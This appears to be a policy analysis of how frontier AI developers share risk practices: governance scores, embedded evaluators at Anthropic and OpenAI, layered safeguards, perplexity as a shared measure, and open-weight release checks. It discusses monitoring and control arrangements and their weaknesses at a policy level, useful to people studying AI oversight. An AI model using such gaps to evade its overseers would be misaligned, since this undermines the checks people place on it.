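| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% | 39% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% | 44% |

The overall ceiling differs between versions of the paper. The 54% figure matches the average of the four equally weighted categories above: (75 + 54 + 47 + 39) ÷ 4 = 53.75.

Companies have little to copy from each other in risk analysis. All 12 scored below 25% for defining their risk tolerance. In governance, they have a good example, but many have not followed it. Anthropic's description of its Responsible Scaling Officer scored 75%, and other companies could easily write something similar, yet the median score for having such an officer is zero. Seven of the 12 companies also scored zero for involving internal auditors, even though most large companies routinely use them.

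Stelling and colleagues point to precedents in other industries, which explain why good governance provisions exist but not why so few companies have them. The provisions may just spread slowly. Chief risk officers took at least 14 years to become universal at the large American banks that Ellul and Yerramilli studied.

Another explanation is that governance provisions take power from the people who would have to adopt them. A chief executive keeps full control after adding a test of a model's hacking ability, but gives some up by creating an officer who can refuse a launch. Replacing "we may" with a rival's "we will" is also legally riskier now, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. That fine is tiny for a company of Anthropic's size, but a public finding that it broke its safety rules would be more damaging.

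Companies may also know that a practice exists without knowing how to do it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, often talks to researchers who read other companies' system cards and risk reports for practical ideas. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that these documents are the main way competitors learn about each other's work, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. But the documents are rarely detailed enough to be as helpful as they could be. A competitor who reads "we monitor our internal agents" learns almost nothing about which actions to flag or how many false alarms to expect.

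The peer ceiling probably overstates what companies could borrow. It takes the highest of 12 scores on each criterion, and the highest score is the one most likely to include a generous error. If all 12 companies deserved 20% on some criterion and the scorers' errors had a standard deviation of ten points, the highest score would average about 36%. Part of the governance ceiling probably comes from G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write. Some provisions may also not combine well. For example, a company that copied both Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's safety committee would need to work out which one prevails.

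### Embedded evaluators on different terms

The practice that has spread fastest between companies recently is having outside evaluators work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the failure behind the breach at Hugging Face, because that failure arose much earlier in development.

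In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12. In October, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models).

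The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of two of OpenAI's assessors. It draws on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Some details of Apollo's terms come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

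| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people; no end date announced | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training versions, data and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
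| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Two public reports | One public report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic decides what falls within categories set in advance | OpenAI may request it for confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may request it for non-public material |

The publication rules are similar. Both companies can remove confidential evidence, and the evaluators can tell readers when this affects their conclusions. The breadth of access differs much more. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more, which OpenAI can refuse, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

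Access to staff also differs. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group called Nightingale, complains that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee with a serious concern might reasonably decide not to contact Apollo under these rules.

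OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. There are indeed no standards, but Anthropic's terms had been public for a month, so OpenAI had at least one example to copy. Mowshowitz welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's work.

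Under OpenAI's arrangement, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and can raise disputes over access with the committee. Other companies would struggle to copy this, because any without an independent committee would first have to create one. A company's governance structure therefore affects what happens to an evaluator's findings, even if it doesn't determine how much the evaluator sees.

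The five traits don't easily explain why the terms differ, because Anthropic and OpenAI are alike on most of them. It's also unclear how far OpenAI was imitating Anthropic. Both companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, so each might have done something similar without the other's example.

METR's pilot study of early 2026 is better evidence that different kinds of companies can give outsiders deep access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. The study, which covered mid-February to mid-March, suggests that a limited review can work under several kinds of ownership, but a permanent team would require more from a company than a one-month study does.

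A harsher objection is that embedded evaluators cannot restrain their host company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has, and that METR has close social ties to people at AI companies, which it discloses. An accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to resident bank examiners, and Gyges is right that this makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because a bank cannot send its examiners away.

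The point about staff is also partly right. METR's assessment of automated research at Anthropic, a company of more than 5,000 people, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. Yet METR has published several conclusions critical of Anthropic, including that one of Anthropic's risk reports was far from adequate. Evaluators without authority can still inform the public and the board, but they would be more useful if somebody else had the power to act on their findings.

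How far the practice spreads may depend on money. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, or at least $400 million a year between them, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator. Pooled funding would matter most to small developers, which can't match these sums.

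### The same safeguards with unequal results

Developers can also adopt the same kinds of safeguard and get very different protection from them. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI, one of the outside testers of GPT-5.5, proposed a minimum standard assembled from safeguards some developers already used. The models it tested still differed widely in how well they were protected.

Each safeguard was already in use somewhere, so developers can't easily argue that the standard is technically out of reach. But the same safeguard can work much better at one company than at another. Suppose two companies each use three independent layers of protection. At the first, each layer stops 80% of harmful requests, so 0.8% get through all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). At the second, each layer stops half, so 12.5% get through. Both companies would pass a checklist that asked only whether the three layers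 were in place, but the second would let through about 16 times as many harmful requests.

The quality of a filter depends on examples of misuse, staff who keep updating it, and a willingness to annoy some legitimate customers. Companies rarely publish their examples of misuse, and they can't pass on the staff or the willingness through publication. A minimum standard would therefore do more good by specifying a result, such as how long safeguards must withstand skilled testers, than by listing the safeguards.

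### A yardstick each company measures differently

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, after its initial training and before later training teaches it to follow instructions or solve problems. The calculation starts from the probability *p* that the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next:

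loss = −(average of ln *p*), and perplexity = e^loss

Lower loss and perplexity are better. If a model gives every correct fragment a probability of 0.4, its loss is about 0.92 and its perplexity is 2.5, which is equivalent to choosing among 2.5 equally likely options.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures back to GPT-3.5, although he acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs that concern. He proposes that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

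Kaplan (2026) answered for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calling the article valuable and publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. But Kaplan argued that limits based on loss have three drawbacks. Loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later. Companies can change the number by adjusting what they train on or how they run the test. A limit on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

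His figures for OpenAI's models illustrate the first problem. "Capability" here is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Loss | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed on a minimum loss of 0.88, GPT-4.5 would have broken the limit and o3 would have been allowed, even though o3 was more capable by 12 points. This is a strong argument against using loss alone, but a weaker one against Pachocki's actual proposal, which also allows other measurements.

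A limit on loss might still slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held under a limit, a year's progress would take about 1.9 years (1 ÷ 0.52). Ivanov treats this slowdown as the most a limit could achieve and isn't sure the result applies to the leading closed models. Companies barred from improving the first stage of training would presumably put more effort into the later ones.

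The bigger obstacle to sharing the measure is that each company calculates loss on its own private code. Kaplan notes that outsiders can compare how fast two companies' loss curves fall but not the loss values themselves. Average loss also depends on how a model divides text. Suppose one model splits a file into 250 fragments with an average loss of 0.8, for a total of 200, and another splits it into 300 fragments with an average loss of 0.7, for a total of 210. The second model has the lower average but predicted the file less well.

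An outside evaluator could solve much of this by keeping a secret set of text, testing every company's models on it, and adjusting the total for the text's length. Companies would have to trust the evaluator with early access to their models, which Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to allow in other work.

Anthropic's preferred measures have problems as well. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. All three depend on internal records that another company might keep differently. Even the capability index's results depend on which models are included. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, but at 1.4 times when it included models from all developers.

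The willingness to publish spread between companies within two weeks, but they did not adopt a common measure. Each company understandably offered one it already tracked, since it had years of its own data and knew how the measure behaved.

### Five routes between companies

Law spreads risk processes to more companies at once than any other route, and it is the only route that reaches companies that don't want to copy others. It is much better at spreading things an official can check, such as whether a framework exists, than good judgment about a threshold.

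The Frontier Model Forum is better suited to spreading methods. For example, it helped fund a laboratory trial with novices that would have been expensive for one company to run. Its members score well on voluntary commitments, but most were large and interested in safety before they joined. A start-up outside the Forum can read its reports but may have no one available to act on them.

A new standards body may soon help spread risk processes between companies. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies plan to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. They know more than any regulator about how to test frontier models. But all three keep their best models closed, so their standards could easily rely on filters and monitoring that an open-weight developer cannot use. All three have also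 weakened their own pause commitments, so a body they control seems unlikely to set a strict one. Cotra thinks the industry lacks the basic evidence needed to build standards for loss of control, including a shared account of what each company currently does. If she is right, the body should begin by getting its founders to publish more.

Staff who change jobs bring practical knowledge that reports leave out. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Jan Leike made the same move in 2024. An experienced tester knows which tests were a waste of time and can use that knowledge at a new employer without sharing confidential documents. But authority does not transfer with the person, so a researcher who could delay a launch at one company may be unable to do so at the next.

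Shared evaluators may be the most promising way for testing practices to spread, because they can use the same method at several companies and compare the results. Apollo Research has tested models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Evaluators sign confidentiality agreements, so they can't tell one client how another's monitoring works, but what they see at one client can help them ask the next one better questions. However, companies may also come to share an evaluator's blind spots. If METR's method misses some kind of failure, its evaluations will miss that failure at every company where it uses the method.

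According to EconoTimes, Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A common rule on access would prevent companies from using "embedded" to describe very different arrangements.

### What a process needs in order to transfer

Three conditions explain most of the cases above. A process needs staff who can carry it out, and some processes need control over the model weights after release. A process that can stop a launch also needs a decision-maker who doesn't depend on the launch. The table applies these conditions to common processes.

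| Process | Staff needed | Control over weights after release | Independent decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds | Few | Not needed | Not needed to write them, but needed to enforce them |
| Outside tests before release | Some, to prepare access | Not needed | Useful, to receive the results |
| Retraining a model to find its worst abilities | Specialists, with computing power | Not needed | Useful, to judge the results |
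| Filters and monitoring | Many, continuously | Essential | Not needed |
| Payments for reported weaknesses | Some, to check and fix them | Essential for fixing the released model | Not needed |
| Power to halt a release | Few | Not needed, if used before release | Essential |

A hypothetical start-up has 300 staff, five of whom work on safety, and sells access to a closed model. It can borrow thresholds from a larger company's framework at almost no cost, though it should check that they suit the harms its customers might cause. Outside tests are harder to adopt because they take money and staff time. If a full set costs $2 million, that would be 4% of revenue for a company earning $50 million a year, but only about 0.01% of what Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026. Assigning one person to help the evaluators full-time would use a fifth of the start-up's safety team. Shared or government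 funding would make the most difference for outside testing.

The start-up's cheapest improvement would be in governance, such as giving one outside director who owns no shares the right to see test results and delay a release. This would need hardly any staff, and warnings would pass through few layers of management. Yet Cohere and Magic scored only 7% and 10% for risk governance. Cost does not explain such low scores well. Founders and investors may dislike giving anyone the power to delay a release, or may think their models are too far behind the frontier to need that check.

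Open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and Mistral face a different limit, which money wouldn't remove, because filters and monitoring can protect the versions they host but not the copies people download. They would gain little by copying most of a closed developer's safeguards, and should put their effort into the period before release. The best practice to copy is OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss, because it tests the model as an attacker could modify it. They could also offer a model through their own interface for a few months before publishing the weights, to find some problems while they can still withdraw it.

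Open weights make some kinds of scrutiny easier. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has pointed out that reproducing a test may require access to a model's weights, and Ivanov could compare perplexity across open-weight models without any company's permission. But outsiders get this access only once the release is irreversible. Open-weight developers therefore most need someone independent who can block a release beforehand, and none of the four open-weight developers the Future of Life Institute graded has publicly named such a person.
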